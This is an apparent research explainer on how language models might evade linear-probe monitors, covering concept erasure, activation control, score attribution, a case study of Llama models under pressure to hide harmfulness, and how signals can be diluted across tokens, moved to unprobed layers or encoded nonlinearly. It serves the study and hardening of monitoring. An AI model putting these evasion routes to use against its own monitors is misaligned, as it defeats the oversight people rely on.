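Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on parts of speech in BERT, a language model from 2018. With 18 categories, LEACE had to delete 17 directions. Nullspace projection deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had reported a similar contrast for gender in word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and it disturbed the rest of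 the space less.

So there is no single count of the directions that carry a concept linearly. Many directions could support at least a weak probe, because the average reading along any direction that isn't perpendicular to δ differs with and without the concept, but one well-chosen deletion disables all of these probes.

The LEACE experiments also included a random-subspace control, which the component count lacked. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69, so the damage came from the particular directions erased, not their number.

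The guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and only for those data taken as a whole. Suppose deception raises h₁ by 1 in medical conversations and lowers it by 1 in legal ones. With equal numbers of each, average h₁ is the same for deceptive and honest conversations, so a linear probe trained on all the conversations fails, but one trained only on the medical conversations works. He and colleagues found this kind of remaining information after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. Nonlinear classifiers may also still detect the concept after linear erasure.

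A new linear probe trained on the shifted activations should have a signal to detect unless the mean difference between texts with and without the concept is close to zero after the shift. If only the texts with the concept shift, this difference equals the original mean difference δ plus the mean shift. McGuinness and colleagues trained their test probes on ordinary activations, so the low recall shows that the model evaded those probes but doesn't show how much linear information remained.

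### Which directions can a model control?

The geometry describes which shifts would work, but a model also has to be able to produce them. Several studies have tested which directions a model can move on request, without changing its weights. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people watch a live signal of their own brain activity and try to change it. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were given up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral conduct. Each sentence was labeled 0 if the model's average activation on it fell below the median along a chosen axis, and 1 if it fell above. The model then had to make its activation match a given label on one more sentence. In the explicit version of the task, the model wrote that sentence itself. In the implicit version, the researchers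 supplied it, so the model could only change how it processed the words.

The axes were a probe direction for morality and the principal components ranked 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Li and colleagues measured control by Cohen's d, the difference between the average readings under the two labels divided by the standard deviation of the readings. Control was strongest along the probe direction, and stronger along early components than late ones. It was much weaker when the model couldn't choose the sentence.

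Li and colleagues also checked whether the models could move one component without moving the others, by dividing the effect on the target component by the average effect across components. On average, this ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. From these results, they infer that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in an activation.

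That estimate is rough, because they tested no component between 32 and 128 and chose the cutoff of 1 themselves. The model's control was also imprecise, since requests aimed at other axes usually moved an early component more than requests aimed at that component did. The range of 32 to 128 isn't comparable with the 11 components in *Neural Chameleons*. That number describes how variance is spread, while the range describes how far down the ranking a model can still move a component selectively.

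A more basic objection is that the explicit task may not require control over activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that a model that has seen kind sentences labelled 1 can write another sentence that is kind, and the words will produce the activations. They had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn without explaining it. Across three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. On a sentiment task, the probe's output rose over the session whether the score rewarded a high output, rewarded a low one or was random, so testing only the first condition would have made the rise look like control.

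*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) measured, on the same scale, how far models could shift activations by choosing their words and how far they could shift them with the words fixed. It tested ten open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, using 42 readings of the activations, scaled so that nearly all reference sentences fell within a 100-point range. Gemma 4 31B moved its own readings by 24 points when it could write the sentences. But the sentences it wrote for other models moved their readings by similar amounts, which suggests that the shift came mostly from the choice of words. With a fixed sentence, seven of the ten models showed no control, and the other three separated the readings by at most about 2 points. In another test with six safety probes, no model learned to lower the score, though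 one learned to raise it.

In the explicit task, a model can lower a probe's score by writing different text, so the large effects there are weak evidence that models can shift their activations while the text stays the same. The fixed-sentence results are better evidence on that point, and they show effects close to zero for most models.

Models seem to control their activations better when the request names a concept than when it gives only a score. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models writing an unrelated sentence represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to, and the paper calls the ability "highly imperfect". *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 25 models on this kind of control, with results from 0.059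 to 0.538. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the control was concentrated in the deeper half of the network. Research on named concepts and research on scores may disagree because a model given only a score has to work out which direction the score depends on.

All of these experiments kept the weights fixed. Li and colleagues note that people and animals have learned to control single neurons, but usually in experiments lasting hours or days, long enough for the connections between neurons to change. The counterpart in a language model is further training, so the estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions does not limit the shifts a model could produce after it.

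## Which components write the signal a probe reads, and how does it fade?

Subtracting one set of activations from another shows how far a model's internal state moved along the probe direction, but not which parts of the network moved it. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, researchers can trace a linear probe's score back to the components that contributed to it.

### Splitting a score into contributions

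With the activation written as e + o₁ + … + oₖ, the token's starting vector plus the layers' outputs, the score splits in the same way:

w·h + b = w·e + w·o₁ + … + w·oₖ + b

Each term is one component's contribution, which is positive if the component raises the score and negative if it lowers it. A layer's contribution can be split further, because its attention part and feed-forward block add separate outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads inside an attention part also work independently and add separate vectors. In a feed-forward block, neuron i writes along a fixed direction vᵢ with a strength mᵢ that depends on the input, so it contributes mᵢ(w·vᵢ) to the score.

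In the toy network, suppose the activation (2, 1, 0) builds up from four vectors:

- the token's starting vector, (0.2, 0, 0.5)
- the attention part of layer 1, (1.5, 0.4, 0)
- the feed-forward block of layer 1, (0.8, 0.6, −0.5)
- the attention part of layer 2, (−0.5, 0, 0)

The probe reads only the first number, so the contributions are 0.2, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.5, which add up to its score of 2. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a probe that predicts how two things are related. It sums each attention head's contributions, and a negative total counts as evidence against the probe's prediction.

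The split is exact, but it doesn't predict how removing a component changes the score, because later components also read the stream. If the attention part of layer 2 writes −0.5 only in response to the feed-forward block's output, removing that block also removes the −0.5, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 0.8. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists what a direct contribution leaves out when researchers use it to estimate an attention head's effect on a model's answer. Normalisation rescales the contribution, and later attention can amplify or cancel it, sometimes so strongly that the true effect has the opposite sign. Later feed-forward blocks can also turn the head's output into relevant information that no linear probe could have found at the earlier layer.

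Palit, Draye and colleagues also traced scores through these later steps in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). They replaced the feed-forward blocks with a network that imitates them using a few active features at a time, then listed the features that led to a probe's score and those that led to the model's next token. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. When they instead removed the features that mattered only to the next token, that token changed every time and the average score was almost unchanged at 101.8.

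The drop in the score is expected, because the researchers picked those features for their influence on it. The unchanged tokens are more informative, because they suggest that much of a probe's signal can fade without affecting the next token. This separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases. Even when the next token stays the same, the rest of the reply might change.

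### Weaker, reversed or outweighed

A score can fall because a writer contributes less, because its contribution changes sign, or because other writers outweigh it. Here are three ways for the toy probe's score to fall from 2 to 0.8, below the alarm level of 1:

| Contribution to the score | At the start | Weaker | Reversed | Outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
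| Attention, layer 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Attention, layer 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Score | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The shift along the probe direction is −1.2 in every case, but removing a contribution can distinguish the cases. Deleting the weakened contribution lowers the score further, from 0.8 to 0.5, because it was still positive. Deleting the reversed one raises the score to 1.2 and triggers the alarm again. In the outweighed case, deleting either of the large positive contributions lowers the score, while deleting the −1.7 raises it to 2.5. The results are less clear in a real network, partly because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which is called self-repair.

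A component that writes against the probe's signal may have nothing to do with evasion. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space in the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative, perhaps only on some inputs.

Ordinary training can lower a probe's reading through many small changes of all these kinds. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) traces the change neuron by neuron in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models were made less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one text over the other in each pair. The training did not target a probe, and the models' text did become less toxic, so the lower reading correctly reflected a change in behaviour.

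The neurons' write directions barely changed, with a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new ones. Their strengths m changed instead, mostly by small amounts. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxicity reading than before, and the rest contributed more, so the overall fall was the small difference between a large total decrease and a large total increase.

If a neuron with w·v = 0.5 drops in strength from 4 to 1, its contribution to the reading falls from 2 to 0.5. If a neuron with w·v = −0.5 rises in strength from 1 to 4, its contribution falls from −0.5 to −2, which lowers the reading by the same 1.5. Strengths can also be negative, so Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that lowered the reading into four groups, by the sign of w·v and the sign of the original strength.

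The 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity after DPO, as measured by a separate text classifier. An earlier explanation had credited DPO's effect to a few "toxic neurons" becoming less active. Setting all four groups of neurons in the original model to their post-DPO strengths reproduced 85% to 121% of the drop. The figure can exceed 100% because the four groups exclude the neurons that pushed the probe's reading up.

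### Two models trained to keep harmfulness visible

A 2026 case study on the forum LessWrong measured how the individual components that write a probe's signal change during attempts to evade the probe. It examined two of Meta's Llama 3.2 chat models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, after further training with a method that Bailey and colleagues had introduced as a defence. The method keeps a set of harmfulness probes fixed and adjusts the model so that the probes still detect harmful content despite attempts to evade them.

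This training left the original weights unchanged and learned a small set of added weights. Each model had six linear probes at different layers. A writer is the final matrix of an attention or feed-forward block, and its full output is the sum of what its original and added weights produce.

The researcher gave the models inputs that put four increasing levels of pressure on the score, and measured what the components that write the signal added along the probe direction. Each model size had only one training run, so differences between the two models may have nothing to do with size. The study also had no control model trained the same way but without the probes, so training with the probes may not have caused the patterns.

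The added weights had clearly learned to write the signal that the probes read. In the components that write this signal, the added weights' strongest output direction had a cosine with the probe direction of 0.59 to 0.66 in the 1B model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the 3B model. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

A writer's added weights can be split into at most 64 channels. A channel takes one reading of the input x along a direction v, multiplies it by a fixed strength s, and writes the result along a direction u. What it adds along the probe direction is therefore

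s × (v·x) × (w·u)

After training, s and w·u are fixed, so only the reading v·x can change from one input to the next. If the reading shrinks, the channel writes a weaker signal. If it changes sign, the channel's signal along the probe direction reverses, even though its weights are still aligned with the probe.

In the 3B model, the strongest channels produced 96% to 100% of the added weights' response along the probe direction. In the 1B model they produced 101% to 102%, because the other channels slightly opposed them. The response was thus almost one-dimensional, even though the strongest channel held only 40% to 66% of the added weights' total squared strength.

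The activations as a whole moved much further than the geometry required to evade the probe. At the strongest pressure, the outputs of the modules with added weights changed by about 75% of their normal length in the 1B model and 80% in the 3B model. Harmless requests under the same pressure produced changes of 82% and 69%, so the size of the change was not specific to harmful content.

### Suppression without a full reversal

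The table shows how much the added weights contributed along the probe direction on harmful requests, how far the full writer output moved from its value without pressure, and how many of the models' replies the probes flagged. The writer figures were measured on fixed text and averaged over both kinds of writer at the probed layers. The flags were counted on replies the models generated freely.

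| Pressure on the score | 1B: added weights | 1B: shift in full output | 1B: flagged | 3B: added weights | 3B: shift in full output | 3B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.005 | 0 | 95% | +0.062 | 0 | 100% |
| Level 1 | +0.017 | −0.10 | 22% | +0.085 | −0.06 | 62% |
| Level 2 | +0.019 | −0.19 | 2% | +0.060 | −0.23 | 35% |
| Level 3 | +0.022 | −0.25 | 0% | +0.033 | −0.42 | 13% |
| Level 4 | +0.024 | −0.31 | 0% | +0.021 | −0.53 | 0% |

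In the 1B model, the added weights worked as intended throughout. Their contribution grew as the pressure rose, but only by 0.019, compared with a shift of −0.31, so the rest of the writers' output outweighed them. In the 3B model, their contribution also grew at first, then faded. At the strongest pressure it had fallen by about two thirds but was still positive.

Even in the 3B model, the added weights' contribution faded by only 0.041, about 8% of the full shift of −0.53. The other 92% came through the writers' original weights. Those weights were the same for every input, so the difference must have come from the output of earlier parts of the network.

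Whether a contribution has reversed also depends on the baseline. The case study measures it from zero, but a probe has to separate harmful text from harmless text, and the added weights also contributed on harmless requests. Without pressure, their contribution in the 3B model was 0.020 higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, which puts the harmless average at about +0.042. At the strongest pressure, their contribution on harmful requests was half that harmless average. It was still positive, but it no longer helped to tell the two apart.

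The 3B model's added weights were suppressed, but the full writer output reversed relative to harmless text. Without pressure, the full output along the probe direction was higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, by 0.34 in the 3B model and 0.18 in the 1B model. Under pressure, it fell by 0.53 and 0.31 on harmful requests, leaving it below its normal level on harmless ones in both models.

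### Direct effects and effects through earlier layers

Added weights in one layer can influence a later writer in two ways. They can be part of that writer, or they can change the input it receives. Let W be the writer's original weights and D its added weights. Let x be its input when every writer has its added weights, and x₀ its input when none does. The total effect of the added weights on this writer's output is then

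(W + D)x − Wx₀ = Dx + W(x − x₀)

Dx is the direct effect, and W(x − x₀) is the effect of earlier layers, passed through the writer's original weights. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, if W = 0.5, D = 0.1, x = 3 and x₀ = 2, the total is (0.5 + 0.1) × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. The direct effect is 0.3, and the other 0.5 comes from earlier layers.

The case study made this kind of split by removing the added weights from all the writers and running the same inputs again. In the feed-forward writers, the effect was mostly direct. The indirect part, which came through earlier layers, was usually less than a fifth the size of the direct part and never much more than half. In the attention writers of the 1B model, the indirect part was 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as the direct part. In those of the 3B model, it was a little over twice as large at the two lower levels of pressure. That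 makes sense, because an attention component mostly passes on information already in the stream.

The one clear reversal among the added weights was also in the 3B model's attention writers. Their total effect fell by about 99% between the weakest pressure and the strongest. At the strongest pressure, the direct part was negative, and only a slightly larger positive part from earlier layers kept the total above zero. The average of +0.021 in the table does not show this because it combines attention writers with feed-forward writers, whose direct part stayed positive.

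Other added weights were in the matrices that read from the stream. These weights can support a probe's signal without writing any of it. Switching them off changed the writers' output, again mainly through the writers' original weights. In the attention writers of the 3B model at the strongest pressure, the reading-side weights raised the output along the probe direction by 0.024, and the writers' own added weights contributed nothing to that increase.

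*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) tested a different set of models by copying outputs from a model that evaded a probe into the original model. Copying feed-forward outputs lowered detection more, on average, than copying attention outputs. This held mostly in early layers and near the probed layer.

### Removing the part that points along the probe

If the added weights were writing a signal that hid harmfulness, removing the part of them that pointed along the probe direction should have raised the score. The researcher removed that part from the writers at all six probed layers and, as a control, removed an equally large part along random directions at right angles to the probe. Relative to the control, the score fell in both models at every level of pressure. At the weakest pressure, the share of flagged replies fell from 22% to about 10% in the 1B model and from 62% to about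 53% in the 3B model. The removed part had therefore been raising the score, as a weakened writer does in the toy network.

The effect shrank as the pressure rose, from −0.025 to −0.010 in the 1B model and from −0.047 to −0.003 in the 3B model. Some of this shrinkage comes from how the score is calculated. Logistic regression gives a score from 0 to 1, and near a score of p, a small change in w·h + b moves the score by p(1 − p) times as much. In the 1B model, the average score fell from 0.36 at the weakest pressure to 0.08 at the strongest, which cuts that factor to a third. This is enough to explain the whole decline in that model, and it fits with the added weights staying active. In the 3B model, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.02, which cuts the factor about elevenfold, while the measured effect shrank about sixteenfold. The signal itself may therefore also have faded in the 3B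 model, though the estimate is rough because the scores are averages over many tokens and layers.

The researcher reused the same inputs after each edit, so the result shows what the removed part did on those inputs but not how the edited model would perform on new inputs optimised for it. The researcher also kept the same alarm threshold, although removing the part lowered scores on harmless requests as well. An operator who reset the threshold afterwards might therefore recover some of the lost detections.

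### High scores on requests the model refused

Without any pressure on the score, the models usually refused harmful requests. A separate model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.05 for the 1B model and 0.09 for the 3B model. The probes still flagged 95% of the 1B model's replies and 100% of the 3B model's.

At the strongest pressure, by contrast, the replies averaged 0.81 for harmfulness in both models, and the probes flagged none of them. The probes flagged every reply to comparison inputs that produced similarly harmful replies without any pressure on the score, so harmful replies alone did not make the score fall. The tests covered only 20 harmful prompts, with three versions of each at every level of pressure. Zero flags on 20 independent prompts would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

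The separate directions for harmfulness and refusal probably explain the flags on refused requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with activations at the last token before the reply, in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that a model accepted mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The activations therefore reflected the harm in the request at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse just before the reply.

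They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, and steered the model. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Yes". Steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No", the usual start of a refusal, even though "No" here meant the request was harmless.

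The case study's probes read the tokens of the reply, yet they flagged polite refusals, so those tokens must carry information about the request. A high score is better evidence that the conversation contains harmful content than that the model is helping with it.

This also changes what the false positive rate means. The researcher set each threshold so that 5 of 500 harmless examples (1%) scored above it. That rate is the relevant one if an operator wants to detect harmful requests. But if the operator wants to detect harmful replies, every flagged refusal is a false positive, and the rate on refused harmful requests would be close to 100%. A probe for harmful replies needs refusals of harmful requests among its negative examples, both in training and when the operator sets the threshold.

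## How can information move to other layers or tokens?

A probe can miss a concept because it reads the wrong token or layer. In the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, for example, activations reflected the harm in a request at one token and the decision to refuse at another. The activations for a text form a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. In a model with 80 layers, a probe that reads every token at one layer covers 1.25% of the grid, and one that reads only the last token at one layer covers a single cell.

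### How attention copies information

Information stays in its column as it passes up through the layers. Only attention can carry information to another column, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues note in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). For the token at position t, an attention head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one, and computes

output at token t = a₁(V·h at token 1) + … + aₜ(V·h at token t)

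The weights add up to 1, and V is a matrix that determines what the head copies. The sum ends at t because heads in these models can only use information from the current token and earlier ones. A head in layer 5 reads the activations that layer 4 produced, so information in one cell can reach only higher layers, at the same token or later ones. In a grid of four tokens and three layers, information in the second token's layer-1 cell can reach six of the other 11 cells.

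Suppose token 2 in the toy network has the activation (2, 1, 0) after layer 1, and the other tokens have zeros. In layer 2, an attention head at token 4 gives token 2 a weight of 0.8 and copies all three numbers, which puts (1.6, 0.8, 0) at token 4. If the reply depends on token 4, the sum of 2.4 is enough to make the reply deceptive. But the original activation remains at token 2, so a probe on that token still gives a score of 2. The score would fall only if a later component erased the original by adding (−2, −1, 0) and the probe read a layer after that.

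Copying within a single run doesn't evade a probe by itself. A concept has relocated if it appears at different layers or tokens in a run after some change than in a run before it. For example, further training could lead a model to compute a concept at a later or earlier layer. But the concept can't appear at a token that comes before the words that reveal it.

A model may also hold the same information at several layers or tokens at once. If the copy that the probe reads fades and the behaviour depends on another copy, the probe fails even though the information has not appeared anywhere new.

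A probe that reads more layers and tokens is harder to evade in these ways, but only if it gives weight to the ones the information moves to. Suppose a probe reads two layers, and the first is enough to classify all its training examples. It may learn a weight near zero for the second layer, and it would then miss a concept that moved there.

### Information at commas, periods and background patches

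Models can gather information at tokens whose own meaning has little to do with it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two early families of language models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. One test used stories such as one in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to complete "John feels very". They replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a story with the opposite preferences, and measured how much less the model then favored the right word over the wrong one.

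Replacing the phrases about parties, but not the commas after them, reduced the preference by 38%. Replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%. The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words that expressed the feeling. The attention weights were held fixed during the test so that the model couldn't attend to other tokens instead.

Punctuation mattered more when the story was longer. Replacing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases about parties when no extra text followed those phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed them.

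Tigges and colleagues also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Erasing it at the commas alone cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half the full drop. The commas look less important when measured by the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Erasing the direction everywhere reduced that gap by 71%, and erasing it at the commas reduced it by 18%.

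Some image models concentrate information even more. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined transformers that cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In one large model, about 2% of the tokens had unusually long activation vectors, mostly in uniform background areas. A linear probe identified a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. However, probes could read far more about the whole image from an outlier. A probe reading a single outlier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, against 17.1% for a normal token.

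Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that didn't correspond to any image patch. The outliers disappeared from the patch tokens. This fits the idea that the registers took over the storage, but it doesn't show that the same information went there. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a sparse set of neurons and reports that adding registers without retraining works about as well. A few neurons may therefore be enough to determine which tokens hold this information.

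More recent work suggests that the role of punctuation varies a lot between language models. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from single activations in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Reconstruction was easiest at determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and hardest at nouns and adjectives. This shows where information about the text is readable, but a model may not use it there.

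In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested which layers rely on punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as whether Harry is round, given that Harry is tall and tall people are round. Then they set the activations of chosen tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model could answer from the periods and question marks alone and failed without them. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and of none in Google's Gemma.

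Chauhan and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. For example, they put the activations for "Ben is purple" into a prompt that began "Dave is nice", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, copying the sentence's words worked well in the earliest layers and much less well from about layer 4 onwards. Copying only the period after the sentence worked best at layer 4, where the success rate in DeepSeek jumped from about 20% to 60% before dropping back to 20%. They hypothesise that information passes from the sentence to its period in the first four layers, though they note that not all of their results fit. In Gemma, copying the period had almost no effect.

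Which token a probe should read also depends on the information it is looking for. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how CodeLlama-13B keeps track of objects that people put into boxes and take out again. Editing the signal for "removed" changed the model's answers at the object's name, but not at the box's name. A probe that read only the box's name could miss the signal that the model uses.

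### When later layers make up for earlier ones

The closest evidence on movement between layers comes from studies of self-repair, in which researchers remove a component and later ones compensate. They usually remove it by replacing its output with what it produces on an unrelated text. They then measure the change in the next token's logit, which is the score the model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities. If a component adds 0.5 to a token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

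McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

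Self-repair could hide a concept from a probe if the weakened component comes before the probed layer and the compensating component comes after it. Suppose a component in layer 18 normally adds 2 to a signal, a probe reads that signal after layer 20, and the behaviour requires a signal of at least 1 at the end. If the layer-18 component adds nothing and a component in layer 24 adds 1.4 instead, the probe reads 0 and the behaviour continues. If the compensating component is in layer 19, the probe reads 1.4.

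However, a model can restore its output without representing the concept anywhere new. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families partly compensate for a removed component, though the amount varies greatly from one token to the next. They attribute possibly 30% of this self-repair to normalisation. Removing a component tends to shorten the residual stream, so dividing by its length leaves the rest of it larger. That raises the logit even though no component has added anything new.

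Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. According to them, the components that seem to step in were already responding to the removed signal, usually by working against it. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of deleting a signal outright, they changed its strength λ in steps, where 1 is the normal strength, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component to the original answer roughly followed a straight line:

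contribution = own + γλ

Here own is what the component contributes when λ is zero, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 when the signal is at normal strength, so it opposes the answer. It contributes −0.5 when the signal is at half strength and +1 when the signal is gone. γ is the same throughout, so the component did not switch on to repair the damage, although comparing only the first and last values could suggest that it had.

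The signal could reach 81 directions, and 68 of them responded to it reliably. γ was negative for 52 of these, as in the example, and positive for the other 16. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other directions. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies used different tasks and measured different things.

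If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair should also happen when training or a different input weakens a signal without removing it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers some support for this. It found compensation in GPT-2 XL after researchers removed attention heads and after they stored the model's weights with less precision (quantisation), which leaves every head active. They used a deliberately crude form of quantisation, so the size of the effect may be different for gentler changes.

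These self-repair studies all measured the model's output, but relocation requires a later component to supply the missing information. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether self-repair replaces features as well as logits. The best sign that it can sometimes replace features comes from heads that copy a person's name into the answer. Some later heads seem to copy the name only when earlier ones haven't. Rushing and Nanda report that these backup heads also start copying names when they receive the residual stream from the earlier layer. Other heads, including those that look up the previous token, don't appear to have such backups. Self-repair makes relocation between layers plausible for some kinds of information, but none of these experiments involved evading a probe.

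### Dilution

A probe's score for a text can also fall because the text contains more tokens, without the concept going anywhere. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which 40 score 0.9 and 60 score 0.1. The mean is 0.42. If the text gains 100 tokens that score 0.05 each, the mean becomes

(40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.235

With an alarm level of 0.3, the probe no longer flags the text. The maximum score is still 0.9, and none of the original tokens has changed. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text added at the end can't alter the activations before it. Text added at the beginning could, so the original tokens would need to be checked again.

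Individual token scores can distinguish this dilution from relocation. In the third row of the table, the 40 high-scoring tokens drop to 0.1 and one of the other 60 rises to 0.9. In the fourth row, the concept moves to a layer that the probe doesn't read.

| Case | Mean | Maximum | Average of the original 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dilution by 100 extra tokens | 0.235 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
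| Concept moves to one other token | 0.108 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Concept moves to another layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Changing the aggregation rule is enough to fix the first of these failures. Taking the maximum score across tokens would also catch a concept that moved to another token, if the probe can recognise it there. A probe that learned a concept from nouns and verbs may not recognise it at a comma. If the concept has moved to another layer, no rule for combining the scores will detect it.

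Gupta and Jenner found that whether a monitor withstood evasion depended more on the aggregation rule than on the probe's architecture. This suggests that the concept had not simply moved to a layer that none of the probes read, because then every rule should have failed.

### What would demonstrate relocation

Gupta and Jenner also found that recall fell at layers whose probes the model had not been trained to evade. This general fall is easier to explain by a weaker signal early in the network than by the concept moving from the probed layer to a later one. Whatever an early component leaves out of the residual stream is also missing from later layers unless another component adds it. If the concept had just moved, a probe at the later layer should have done as well as before, or better.

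This is evidence against the concept simply moving to another layer and keeping its old direction. It doesn't rule out the concept both moving and changing direction, because the probes at the other layers learned their directions from the original model. Changes in the text also caused some of the fall.

To demonstrate relocation, researchers would have to show that the signal fell at the layers and tokens the probe reads, that it rose at others, and that the model used it there. A fall alone could be a subspace shift or a change in behaviour. Researchers would also need to measure the signal at the new location before and after the change, on the same text, because a redundant copy might already have been there. A probe can measure this, but it may need training on the changed model.

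Showing that the model uses the signal in the new cells takes a causal intervention, which a probe alone doesn't provide. One option is to replace the activations in those cells with ones from a similar text without the concept. If the behaviour stops, and the same edit had less effect before the change, the model has come to depend on the new location. If the behaviour continues, the result is harder to interpret, because self-repair could have compensated for the edit or attention could have used another copy of the signal.

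None of the studies cited here has shown all three in a model that evades a probe. Gupta and Jenner's measurements at other layers show a fall but no matching rise. Chauhan and colleagues come closest, finding that the effect of a sentence's words drops at about the layer where the effect of its period peaks. Their measure is causal, so it tests whether the model uses the information. But the change happens from layer to layer in ordinary processing, with no probe to evade. It also doesn't show that the signal left the words, because the information could still be readable there after later layers have stopped using it.

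## How can a concept stay in the activations in a form linear probes miss?

A linear probe can miss a concept that is still present at the layer and token it reads, if the network stores the concept in a form that no weighted sum of the activations reveals. For example, suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The concept is present when they match and absent when they differ.

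| h₁ | h₂ | Concept | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | present | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | present | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | absent | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | absent | 0 | −1 |

The average of the two activations with the concept is (0, 0), and so is the average of the two without it. *LEACE* proved that when the averages are equal, linear classifiers can't beat a constant guess on convex measures of error. Logistic regression therefore sets both weights to zero and gives every text a probability of 50%. The product h₁ × h₂ classifies all four cases correctly.

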